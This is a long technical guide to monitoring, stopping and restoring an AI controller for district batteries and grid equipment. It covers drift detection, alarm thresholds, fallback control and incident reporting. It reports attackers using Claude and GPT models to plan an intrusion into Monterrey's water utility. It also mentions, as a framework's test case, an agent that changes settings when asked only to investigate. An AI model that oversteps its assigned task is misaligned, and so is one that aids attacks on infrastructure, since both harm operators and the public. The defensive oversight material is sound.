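Suppose a program forecasts the district's demand every hour. Its errors, actual demand minus forecast, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 MW. The owner wants to detect a lasting change of one standard deviation, so the best allowance is half that, or 0.25 MW. A common threshold is five standard deviations, or 2.5 MW. At hour 3, new car chargers add about 0.5 MW to demand.

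| Hour | Error (MW) | Error minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.05 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 2.65, alarm |

No single error reaches 1 MW, so a conventional alarm set at three standard deviations (1.5 MW) would not have gone off. That alarm is still useful for sudden large errors, and Bourazas notes that engineers often run both tests together. An engineer can also use the total to estimate when the change began. It was last at zero in hour 1, so the engineer would start checking the log at hour 2, one hour before the chargers came on.

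With these settings, and checking for shifts in both directions, the test gives a false alarm every 465 readings on average and detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 10.4, according to JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*. For hourly errors, that means a false alarm about every 19 days and a delay of about 10 hours. The delay is about 38 hours for a shift half as large and 4 hours for one twice as large, according to an approximation in Bourazas's course. Individual intervals vary widely around these averages. For a version of the test that averages 370 readings between false alarms, the median is 255, according to SigmaXL, another maker of statistical software.

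The figures also rely on each error being independent of the one before. Hourly forecast errors usually aren't, because a day that is warmer than forecast pushes them all the same way. Bourazas shows that if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, a one-sided test designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 instead.

The standard remedy is to predict each error from earlier ones and apply the test to the part left unpredicted. This restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection, because the prediction absorbs part of any lasting shift. With a correlation of 0.5, the 10-hour delay in the example grows to a little over a day.

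### Testing the detector

A drift detector with the wrong threshold can run for years without raising an alarm. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a paper on forecasting demand for cloud computing, describes four such mistakes made during development. One version of the detector compared new errors with a reference inflated by data from idle periods. Another triggered only if the error rose by about 0.03, although the typical rise was about 0.005. A dashboard would have shown both detectors running normally and detecting no drift.

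The owner can find such mistakes by adding a known fault to recorded data. For the demand forecaster, an engineer could add 0.5 MW to last month's actual demand and run the detector on the result. The detector should usually raise an alarm within a day or so. If it hasn't after a week, its settings are wrong. The engineer should repeat the test whenever anyone changes the forecaster, because a new model may have a different normal error.

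### French demand forecasts during lockdown

The French lockdown of March 2020 caused a well-measured case of drift. Businesses closed, demand fell, and weekday demand began to resemble Saturday demand. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested the type of model that EDF, the main French electricity provider, used as its lead forecasting tool. The model, trained on data up to August 2019, adds up the separate effects of temperature, time of year, type of day and recent demand.

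The model's average error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in its first month. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, rose from 1,085 MW to 2,961 MW. If most of the increase was steady over-forecasting, that over-forecasting amounted to about 2.5 standard deviations, and a cumulative-sum test would have detected it within about three readings, although correcting the forecasts was harder.

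| Forecast | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Continuously adjusted | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Continuously adjusted, with a reset at lockdown | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Adjusted from Italian data only | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The continuous adjustment uses a Kalman filter, which compares each forecast with actual demand and slightly corrects the model's coefficients. The reset made the filter treat its old coefficients as highly uncertain from the first day of lockdown, so it learned faster. The researchers supplied that date, so the reset relied on human knowledge.

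A correction to a forecasting model can go out of date within weeks. Italy locked down a week before France, and adjustments learned there at first improved the French forecasts, reducing the error over the first two days from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. By the second period, however, Italian demand was recovering faster than French demand, and the adjusted model did much worse than the original.

Obst and colleagues did this work after the event and used measured temperatures instead of forecasts, so errors in live use would probably have been higher. The result also held in a second crisis, the winter of 2022–23, when high prices and a government savings campaign left French demand about 10.6% below its expected level. In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) found an average error of 3.5% for a fixed model and 1.9% for one that adjusted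 continuously. The error was 1.6% for a combination of forecasts that also used mobile-phone data on people's locations.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

A large error doesn't always mean the model needs retraining. During a storm in late January 2026, PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid across much of the eastern United States, forecast demand above its winter record of 147 GW, but actual demand stayed below 140 GW. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), PJM's possible explanations included building closures and temperature forecasts that were much too cold.

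Staff can separate these causes by rerunning the forecast with the temperatures that actually occurred, a method called backcasting. If the error mostly disappears, the weather forecast caused most of it and a new demand model would not help. PJM (2023) lists backcasts among its methods for reducing errors, along with routine retraining of its neural networks and a daily review of the results.

Retraining on one storm could make the next forecast worse. S&P Global reported that PJM's demand exceeded its forecast by at least 8% in the December 2022 storm. A model corrected upwards after that storm would have made a larger error in 2026.

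Monthly averages can hide such events. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put PJM's average hourly error for January at 1.73%. Enverus, which sells a competing forecast, calculated that PJM's error was 3.89% for 26 to 30 January. If the two figures are comparable, PJM's error averaged about 1.3% on the other days.

### Why most alarms can be false

Faults are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one five-minute interval in 10,000 contains a faulty reading. A detector catches 99% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the normal intervals. Over 10,000 intervals, or about 35 days, it produces:

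- real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100

With 288 intervals a day, the control room gets roughly three false alarms a day (288 × 0.01 = 2.9) and one real alarm every five weeks, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. An operator who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row will probably dismiss the next one too. CISA and its partners therefore advise owners to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones.

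Reducing false alarms would change this ratio far more than catching the last 1% of faults. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of normal intervals, about half of its alarms would be real. Waiting for two flagged intervals in a row could bring the rate close to that figure, since 1% of 1% is 0.01%. But this delays every alarm by five minutes, misses faults that last one interval, and works less well if the same noise affects both readings. Comparing the demand meter with the relay's separate current sensor is usually better, because the two are less likely to be wrong at the same time.

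### Setting thresholds by consequence

A statistical threshold measures how unusual a reading is, which can be very different from how dangerous it is. The battery filter has a margin of 1 MW, and demand can rise by 0.6 MW before the next setpoint. The largest meter error the filter can tolerate is therefore:

1 − 0.6 = 0.4 MW

An alarm set at 0.4 MW leaves no margin, so the owner might set it at 0.35 MW, just above the meter's stated accuracy of 0.3 MW. This calculation doesn't use the standard deviation of the readings.

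| Deviation | Possible consequence | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Price forecast wrong by five standard deviations | Lost revenue | Review on the next working day |
| Demand forecast 1 MW too low at 3 a.m. | None; the transformer has 6 MW to spare even at full charging | Record it |
| Demand meter wrong by 0.35 MW at the evening peak | Almost all of the filter's margin is gone | Stop charging and check the meter |
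| Transformer 12°C hotter than expected | Possible fan failure and a lower true rating | Alert the operator and reduce the cap |

The same deviation can also matter more at some times than others. In PJM's area, a 1°F temperature change shifts demand by only about 400 MW in mild weather but by about 2,600 MW on hot days. A fixed alarm on temperature error would be too sensitive in spring or not sensitive enough in July. An alarm based on the resulting demand error in megawatts, compared with the reserves available that day, avoids both problems.

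Statistical tests are still useful for slow changes that have no immediate consequence. The owner can set the thresholds by weighing the cost of slower detection against the cost of false alarms, an approach the software company SAS calls economic design. Lowering the cumulative-sum threshold from five standard deviations to four would detect the car chargers about two hours sooner, but false alarms would come about once a week instead of every 19 days. For a forecaster that only affects trading, the earlier detection is probably not worth the extra investigations.

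### Which changes need new tests

DNV recommends dividing an assurance case into modules, so that the owner repeats only the affected work after a change. The case for the batteries could sensibly be divided as follows.

| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | Filter, relay and meter tests | Partial: replay, simulation and two weeks in shadow mode |
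| Vendor update | Filter and relay tests, if the vendor did not supply them | Partial if the vendor documents every change, otherwise full for the product |
| New transformer, meter or battery | Most results on the AI's trading | Partial: ratings, filter, relay, digital twin and hardware tests |
| Wider permissions or a higher cap | Model accuracy | Full for everything the new authority can affect |
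| New use, such as correcting grid frequency | Little beyond basic equipment tests | Full, starting with the worst credible consequence |

A replacement transformer needs new safeguard settings as well as a new permit. If it were rated at 25 MW, the filter would still allow up to 29 MW until someone entered the new rating, and the relay would not act below 31 MW. New housing or a rearranged feeder should also prompt a review of the approval.

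New information can require retesting even if nothing has changed on site. CISA and its partners want vendors that find signs that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action to tell their customers. An owner that receives such a notice should add the reported case to its own tests before deciding whether the old evidence is still good enough.

Small increases in error can add up over several updates. If the owner accepts each monthly update as long as its error is no more than 3% higher than the previous version's, the error could be 43% higher after a year (1.03¹² ≈ 1.43) without any update failing. Testers should therefore compare every new version with the last one that passed a full set of tests.

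### Frequent updates or a frozen model

A frozen model is easier to assure because its test results still apply to the software in use, but the grid around it keeps changing. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) measured the effect of changing demand on models that find the cheapest dispatch for a simulated 118-node grid. When demand became more variable than in training, the typical error or limit violation was two to three times as large, and bigger shifts in demand made the results worse. Training the models with penalties for breaking physical limits did not prevent this. Only methods that also ran an optimisation for each new case kept violations low, and they needed more computing time.

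Retraining can recover accuracy after the data changes. In *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025), a neural network's error on one electricity dataset fell by 27% after retraining on post-change data. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes, however, that a detected change in the data does not necessarily mean that retraining will help. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared monthly retraining with retraining only after detected drift, on 16 series of computer-capacity data. Accuracy was mostly similar, which suggests that many scheduled updates bring little benefit. Retraining after drift worked poorly when there was too little new data.

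Retraining can also teach a model to treat a fault as normal. If the demand meter freezes at 14 MW for a month, a model retrained on that month's data may learn that evening demand is low. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* lists dirt on the panels as a cause of drift and recommends retraining when monitoring detects drift. Cleaning the panels would be better, because a model retrained on data from dirty panels would forecast too little power once they were clean.

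Automatic updating makes such mistakes harder to catch. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks new data, retrains the model, measures its error and can put a new version into service when accuracy falls. This is reasonable for planning outages far ahead, because engineers have time to question a strange forecast. If the same pipeline updated a model that sends setpoints every five minutes, new versions would bypass the release gate.

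As a compromise, an owner could freeze most of the model and let a small part adapt. Obst and colleagues' Kalman filter left the learned effects unchanged and adjusted only ten coefficients. The owner could limit how far each coefficient may move and test the model at those limits before approval. Tight limits would make the model slower to adapt to a sudden change such as a lockdown, so this approach suits gradual changes better.

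For most grids, forecasting models that people review can update often, while controllers should stay frozen between approved versions. If conditions change, the owner can adjust the filter, which is much quicker to retest than the model. For example, if demand starts to rise by up to 0.9 MW between setpoints, the owner can increase the margin to 1.2 MW to cover that rise and the 0.3 MW meter error. On a typical evening, this lowers the charging cap from 3 MW to 2.8 MW while the new version of the AI goes through its tests.

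## Stopping an unsafe AI and restoring service

When an alarm proves real, the asset owner has to stop the AI without making matters worse, keep the district supplied, and decide later whether to put the AI back into service. CISA and its partners advise owners to add the ways an AI can fail, and how to bypass or replace it, to their existing incident and safety procedures. This works better than a separate AI plan, because the person who first notices the trouble may not know that an AI is causing it.

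### The response in order

| Step | For the batteries | Who may act without further permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise the event | The transformer is hotter than its load explains, or the AI's requests make no sense | Anyone on shift |
| 2. Withdraw write authority | The gateway stops accepting the AI's setpoints | The control-room operator, or a monitor automatically |
| 3. Move to the fallback controller | The conventional program takes over, with the safety filter still running | The gateway, automatically |
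| 4. Stabilise the equipment | Keep the transformer below 30 MW, if necessary by disconnecting customers | The operator, up to an amount agreed in advance |
| 5. Preserve evidence | Copy the logs, the model and its settings | The shift engineer |
| 6. Notify | Call the upstream grid company, other sites with the same AI, the vendor and the authorities | The duty manager |
| 7. Investigate | Establish why it happened | Someone who neither built nor approved the AI |

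Operators can take the first four steps without knowing the cause. On 27 July 2026 the town of Braham, Minnesota, announced at 9:34 a.m. that its water plant had gone offline for an unknown reason. It confirmed a cyberattack at 11:25, according to IBTimes UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack'*. A plan that required a diagnosis first would have delayed those steps by almost two hours.

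A false alarm is cheap by comparison with a missed one. If the batteries earn $10,000 a month, an evening without the AI costs at most about $330, and a new transformer costs $2 million:

2,000,000 ÷ 330 ≈ 6,000

On money alone, the operator is right to stop the AI if there is more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance that it will destroy the transformer that evening. The owner should put this in writing, so that operators don't expect to have to defend a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

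Staff can withdraw the AI's write authority without switching it off. If the AI keeps running without write access to the batteries, it keeps recording what it would have done, and investigators can still examine its working memory. If an intruder may be using the AI's computer, staff should unplug its network cable and leave the power on.

An agent that operates switches is harder to stop cleanly. Suppose it has completed two steps of a five-step switching order when the operator revokes its account. The network is left in an arrangement that was meant to be temporary. Before deciding whether to finish or reverse the order, the operator needs a record from the switches themselves of which ones have moved.

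Step 4 needs explicit authority because people put off disconnecting customers longer than any other decision. FirstEnergy's operators did not try it in 2003. For the batteries, the owner could authorise the operator to disconnect up to 10 MW without calling anyone.

The operator's screens may also be wrong. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes a separate campaign against industrial controllers in which intruders altered the data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. During a suspected attack, the operator should check the screen against the relay's separate sensor, or send someone to read the gauge on the transformer.

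### When switching off causes the overload

So far the safe response for the batteries has been to stop charging. That works when they are adding to the transformer's load, but on a hotter evening they may be holding it down. Suppose the district draws 36 MW and the batteries supply 8 MW of it:

36 MW − 8 MW = 28 MW

The transformer is within its rating. If stopping the AI sets battery output to zero, the load jumps to 36 MW, or 120% of the rating. The emergency stop, which was meant to prevent an overload, would then cause one.

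To compare the alternatives, suppose the batteries have 12 MWh left and demand will stay at 36 MW for two hours, then fall below 29 MW. With the filter's 1 MW margin, the transformer should carry at most 29 MW, so battery output and customer disconnections must together cover the other 7 MW.

| Response | Transformer load | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the batteries to zero | 36 MW at once | Immediate overload |
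| Ramp down by 1 MW a minute | 30 MW after two minutes, 36 MW after eight | The same overload, slightly later |
| Hold the last setpoint, 8 MW | 28 MW for 90 minutes | Batteries run out 30 minutes early |
| Reduce to 7 MW | 29 MW for 103 minutes | Batteries run out 17 minutes early |
| Disconnect 1 MW of demand and discharge at 6 MW | 29 MW for two hours | Batteries last until demand falls |
| Disconnect 7 MW, then set the batteries to zero | 29 MW | Many more customers lose supply |

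Holding the last safe setpoint is the best first move because it changes nothing while the operator works out what is happening. A setpoint counts as safe if the measured load on the transformer is acceptable, whatever the AI reports. The hold also needs a time limit because an empty battery cannot follow a discharge setpoint.

A ramp gives people time to react but does not remove the need for the power. It helps when demand is already falling, or when each reduction follows an equal cut in demand.

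Disconnecting customers early can be much less disruptive than doing it late. If operators reduce the batteries' output to 7 MW and wait until they are empty, they would then have to disconnect 7 MW of demand for 17 minutes. Disconnecting 1 MW at the start withholds the same amount of energy, about 2 MWh, but one factory that has agreed to such cuts might cover the full 1 MW.

The protection relay, which opens the batteries' breaker if the transformer stays above 31 MW, needs a similar exception. If demand rose to 40 MW while the batteries supplied 8 MW, the transformer would carry 32 MW, and opening the breaker would raise its load to 40 MW. The relay should therefore disconnect the batteries for overload only when they are charging.

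Fixed manual settings can be just as dangerous on other equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who switched refrigeration valves to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. An owner who plans to switch to manual control should establish which position is safe for each device, and for how long.

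### Running by hand

The best recent evidence on manual operation comes from water utilities. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers disrupted the control systems of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. None of the accounts suggests that AI was running these plants, but staff had to keep the service going after its automatic controls had stopped, as they would if an AI failed.

Braham, Minnesota, which has about 1,700 people, took roughly 90 minutes to bring its water plant back under manual control after a cyberattack, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports an outage of nearly two hours. In Plymouth, staff disconnected equipment at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations and ran it by hand until communications returned.

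Most of the affected utilities kept operating this way, as WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports, and nine systems in Michigan were also attacked without losing safe service. This is encouraging, though state officials were still working out how many of the Minnesota systems had suffered real disruption. Elsewhere, the attacks led to boil-water notices. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that some attackers changed controller passwords, which locked operators out and forced some utilities to run their systems manually for a sustained period.

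Staff have less time to respond on a power grid than in a water system. A full water tower can supply a town for hours while someone drives to the pumps, but a substation has no such reserve unless its batteries are charged. The best-known manual restoration of a grid after a cyberattack took place in Ukraine in December 2015, after intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. The equipment was old enough to be operated by hand, but newer substations may not be.

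The Minnesota reports do not give the number of people involved, and staffing is what limits manual operation over longer periods. One post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people

Four sites need about 17 people, not counting cover for leave or illness, so a crew that can cope for 90 minutes may be far too small for a month.

### CI Fortify's planning assumptions

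On 5 May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare infrastructure companies for a conflict. Writing in POWER, JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense lists its assumptions for electric utilities: attackers already have some access to the OT network; telephone and internet links, vendors and service providers may be unavailable; and the utility cannot count on outside help to restore its systems.

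Under these assumptions, the utility should disconnect its OT from other networks and keep supplying customers, rather than shut down as a precaution. CISA wants plans for safe operation "for weeks to months while isolated". Staff should be ready to replace damaged systems or run them by hand if isolation fails. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA also asks equipment vendors to remove barriers to isolation and recovery.

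CI Fortify has clear consequences for a utility's AI, although it is not specifically about AI. When the utility disconnects, an AI on a vendor's servers stops working. An AI on the utility's own computers may keep running, but its decisions will get worse without current prices or weather forecasts. For the batteries, a sensible plan would be to turn the AI off and charge on a fixed overnight schedule, with the filter still limiting the power.

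More detailed advice followed on 28 July from CISA and its partners in Australia, Britain and Canada. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which published it, gives an example for a fictional transmission company with five steps:

1. Block remote workers from the OT systems.
2. Block remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut every connection between OT and other networks.
4. Cut the less important connections between OT systems.
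5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. A cloud-based AI would lose its connection at step 3, so its fallback has to be running before then.

Isolation also reveals unrecorded dependencies. The Australian Signals Directorate lists shared clocks, login services, storage and backups among them. For example, if the batteries' overnight schedule gets the time from a server on the office network, isolation may make it run early or late. The directorate recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan and testing all vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal what it shares with the others.

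All this costs money and brings in no revenue in an ordinary year. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure* quotes a prediction that many companies will not pay for the ability to disconnect and keep operating. Castellanos expects the gap to be large for utilities that use cloud-connected control systems. His employer sells security services, but the Minnesota attacks support his broader point that companies often have connections they don't know about.

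### Drills

Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's reading of the guidance, notes that CISA wants companies to practise manual operation in drills as well as document it. A drill with the real batteries can take place on a typical evening, when the district draws 26 MW and the batteries supply 8 MW. The operator has to stop the AI and hold the batteries at 8 MW. If someone sets them to zero by mistake, the transformer carries only 26 MW.

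Staff should rehearse the 36 MW evening in a simulator and repeat it with complications, such as a false reading on the main screen, an engineer who doesn't answer the phone, or a vendor the company can no longer reach.

Someone should time each step during a drill. The response time assumed earlier was three minutes to diagnose the problem and four to take control. If a drill shows that taking control takes nine minutes because the password is in a locked office, the owner can move the password or have the gateway act sooner. The smallest shift should also take part in drills. State officials first detected the Minnesota attack on a Sunday, when a utility is unlikely to have all its engineers on site.

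### Has AI caused an incident on a grid?

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an AI system's own decision caused an outage or damaged equipment on a power grid. Outside the grid, confirmed cases of AI affecting physical operations include a fault in how Waymo's driverless cars handled school buses, which led to a recall.

POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic)* sorts 15 major blackouts in 2025 into seven kinds of cause, such as extreme weather, physical failure and faults in protection or control systems. AI is not one of the seven, but this is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because an investigator could classify an AI's mistake as a control-system fault.

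Attackers using AI against infrastructure are a different problem from an owner's AI going wrong. The clearest case is an intrusion at the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to plan the work and write tools. Claude identified a gateway to the utility's operational systems as a likely target, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. The attackers failed to get through it, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that they had compromised operational systems.

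In August, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common type of industrial controller (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). The agencies saw this activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, connects the warning with the attacks on water systems but does not show that AI caused any particular outage. Her sources think AI mainly reduces the time and expertise attackers need to exploit old weaknesses.

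A British power plant was offline for four days after a suspected Iranian attack, but the wider power supply was unaffected. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, reports no role for AI.

Speculation that AI is causing outages has gone further than the evidence. In November, after a week of failures at Microsoft, several banks and the US air traffic system, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI might be responsible. Edwards reports in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* that Mullin was passing on a technology expert's suggestion, and attributes the grounding of flights to unstable legacy equipment.

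The lack of confirmed cases is partly due to how little AI controls on grids so far, and probably also to poor records. If a battery log shows only the final setpoint, an investigator who finds an overheated transformer can't tell whether the AI, the filter or the meter was at fault.

### Reporting deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber-incident reporting law (CIRCIA) | Covered infrastructure companies | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Not yet in force |
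| US Department of Energy and NERC rules | Grid companies | One hour for the most serious events | In force |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Four business days after deciding the incident is material | In force |
| US defence contracting rules | Cleared defence contractors | 72 hours | In force |
| EU cyber-security directive (NIS2) | Essential and important organisations, including electricity companies | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | In force through national laws |
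| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days | Follows the high-risk duties, from December 2027 for infrastructure |

The EU deadlines are those in the laws as adopted in 2022 and 2024, so an owner should check for amendments.

CIRCIA will have the widest reach in the US. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, most private companies report to CISA voluntarily. Who must report under the rule is still unsettled. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains that the proposal exempts some smaller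 companies, but not those that meet separate criteria for their sector.

An AI failure that involves no attacker may fall outside CIRCIA. The law covers events that jeopardise information or a computer system "without lawful authority". If the battery AI overloads the transformer while using its approved account in the approved way, there has been no unauthorised access. The AI Act does cover malfunctions, but it mainly requires the provider to report them, so the asset owner has to tell the provider promptly.

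CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline will start when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Staff should therefore record in the shift log when they first suspected an attack and why. If the same version of the AI runs at 40 other sites, their operators need to know that evening. These calls are the most urgent, although no statute in the table requires them.

### Bringing the AI back

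Service may return within minutes, but returning the AI to control may take weeks. Once the conventional program is running the batteries safely, customers are no worse off and the owner loses only the extra money the AI would have earned, which removes most of the pressure to restart the AI early. The owner should report the two recoveries separately, because a manager who reads "system restored" could otherwise assume that the AI is back in control.

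Investigators can often narrow down the cause by replaying the logged inputs. Suppose version 4.3 of the AI made a dangerous request a week after it replaced version 4.2. If version 4.2 makes the same request from the same inputs, the update probably didn't cause the problem. If version 4.3 makes a safe request after investigators correct the demand reading, the fault lies in the meter or its connection.

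The next step is to return the AI to a known-good state, a recorded version of the model, settings and data that the owner has tested and can restore. All three must be restored together, because the old model with the new settings is an untested combination. The state must also suit the present equipment, so a version approved for a 30 MW transformer is not known to be good for a 25 MW replacement.

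After an attack, the newest backup may contain the intruder's changes. The owner should choose a backup made before the earliest sign of intrusion and compare its fingerprint with a copy kept offline. CISA's July alert recommended verified backups of controller software for the same reason. A backup may also be useless if the program has to contact a licensing server before it will start. CI Fortify tells operators to plan for this dependency.

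Staff should then check the data and exclude any period with false readings from future training. They should also replace the AI's password and keys, close unneeded vendor connections, and confirm that the AI's account can still write only the battery setpoint. A site that has been isolated for weeks will have missed security patches, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that removable media used in the meantime may have introduced malware.

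The owner repeats the tests that the correction affects, as after any other change. The owner also adds the incident as a permanent test, along with variations such as a hotter evening or a less charged battery.

The length of the shadow period should reflect how often the fault appeared. If it showed up on about one evening in ten, 30 clean evenings are reasonable evidence that it has gone:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

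An uncorrected fault would have a 4% chance of staying hidden that long. For a fault that appears only above 35°C, the owner may have to rely on simulation or keep the AI off on hot days. After shadow mode, the AI returns under a new permit with charging capped at 2 MW, as in its first trial. For the first few weeks, the batteries should keep enough energy in reserve for the evening peak, so they can still support the transformer if the AI is stopped again.

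When nobody finds the cause, the batteries could still return to service, because their safety claim depends on the filter and the meter, not on the AI. An agent that switches lines has no comparable protection, so it should go back to only giving advice until someone can explain what it did.

### When to retire it

An owner should retire an AI if the same failure returns after a supposed fix, if the vendor will not provide what investigators need, or if the AI no longer earns enough to justify the work. For example, if the battery AI makes $1,000 a month more than the conventional program, and one investigation with its retesting costs $30,000, a single incident uses up two and a half years of the extra income.

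Retiring an AI needs as much care as installing one. Staff cancel its permit, delete its account and close its network connection. They also check the inventory for anything that still uses the AI's outputs, such as a maintenance program that reads its forecast of battery use. The owner should keep the model and its logs for as long as a regulator, an insurer or an injured person might ask about them.

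## Three failures traced through the whole lifecycle

Much of what people do late in an AI's life depends on earlier preparation. For example, staff can delete a retired AI's account cleanly only if someone gave the AI its own account at the start. Rana, Kozhamzharova and Myeong (2026), in the journal *Smart Cities*, organise the work into AAIGF-E, a framework for power companies, and trace three failures through it: altered sensor readings, an agent that changes settings when asked only to investigate, and a forecaster that becomes less accurate as the grid changes.

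### The AAIGF-E framework

An April 2026 preprint gives the full name as the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector. The framework has 111 controls (specific safeguards or checks) in 11 areas of risk. It also sorts the controls into seven phases, which Rana lists as govern, design, implement, assure, monitor, respond and recover.

The first four phases come before the AI influences live equipment, and 78 of the 111 controls (70%) apply there. The other 33 apply to operation and recovery. This split is reasonable given what the later phases need.

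| Later action | What someone must have done before operation |
|---|---|
| Notice that a meter is wrong | Installed a second sensor and worked out how large an error matters |
| List everything an agent changed | Given the agent its own account and a log it cannot edit |
| Tell whether a forecaster has become worse | Recorded its normal error |
| Hand control to the fallback | Built the fallback and timed the handover |
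| Restore the last good version | Saved the model, settings and data together |

AAIGF-E is meant for the high-voltage grid, where NERC's CIP standards already apply. On his website, Rana calls it an overlay on those standards and argues that no mandatory standard covers a model's integrity, its drift or the influence of its outputs on operators. The framework also cross-references the US government's AI risk framework, an international standard for managing AI, a set of security standards for industrial control systems, and a catalogue of known attacks on AI.

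A district battery would fall outside this scope, but the same phases apply to it. The numbers below come from the battery example, not the *Smart Cities* paper.

### A demand meter that reads low

On a typical evening the district draws 26 MW. Suppose that a fault, or an intruder, makes the demand meter read 21 MW. The safety filter subtracts this reading and its 1 MW margin from the transformer's rating:

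30 − 21 − 1 = 8 MW

The filter should have allowed 3 MW. If the AI asks for 8 MW or more, the filter lets it charge at 8 MW, and the transformer carries:

26 + 8 = 34 MW, or 113% of its rating

The AI and the filter have both worked correctly, but on a false reading. The owner has an alarm that sounds when the reading differs from the forecast by 20%. The forecast is 26 MW and the 5 MW error is 19% of that, so the alarm stays silent.

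Lowering the threshold to 15% would catch this error but not fix the underlying problem. When the AI charges the batteries as fast as the filter allows, the transformer carries 29 MW plus the meter's error. The relay opens the batteries' breaker if the transformer's load stays above 31 MW for several minutes.

| Meter reads low by | Transformer carries | 20% alarm | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 MW | Up to 30 MW | Silent | Not needed |
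| 1 to 2 MW | 30 to 31 MW | Silent | Does not act |
| 2 to 5.2 MW | 31 to 34.2 MW | Silent | Disconnects the batteries |
| More than 5.2 MW | More than 34.2 MW | Sounds | Disconnects the batteries |

The alarm adds almost nothing here, because the relay acts on every lasting error large enough to set off the alarm. Neither catches an error between 1 and 2 MW, which could slightly overload the transformer every evening for months.

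Setting the threshold at 20% is an easy mistake. A data specialist may think of errors as percentages, while a protection engineer knows that this filter can tolerate 0.4 MW. ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that OT engineers may have little experience validating AI and that AI specialists may not know industrial safety standards, so the data specialist and the protection engineer need to set this alarm together.

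An independent sensor on the transformer would expose the error before charging began. With the batteries idle, the transformer's load should equal the district's demand, but the sensor would show 26 MW while the demand meter showed 21 MW. The gateway could then refuse to start charging.

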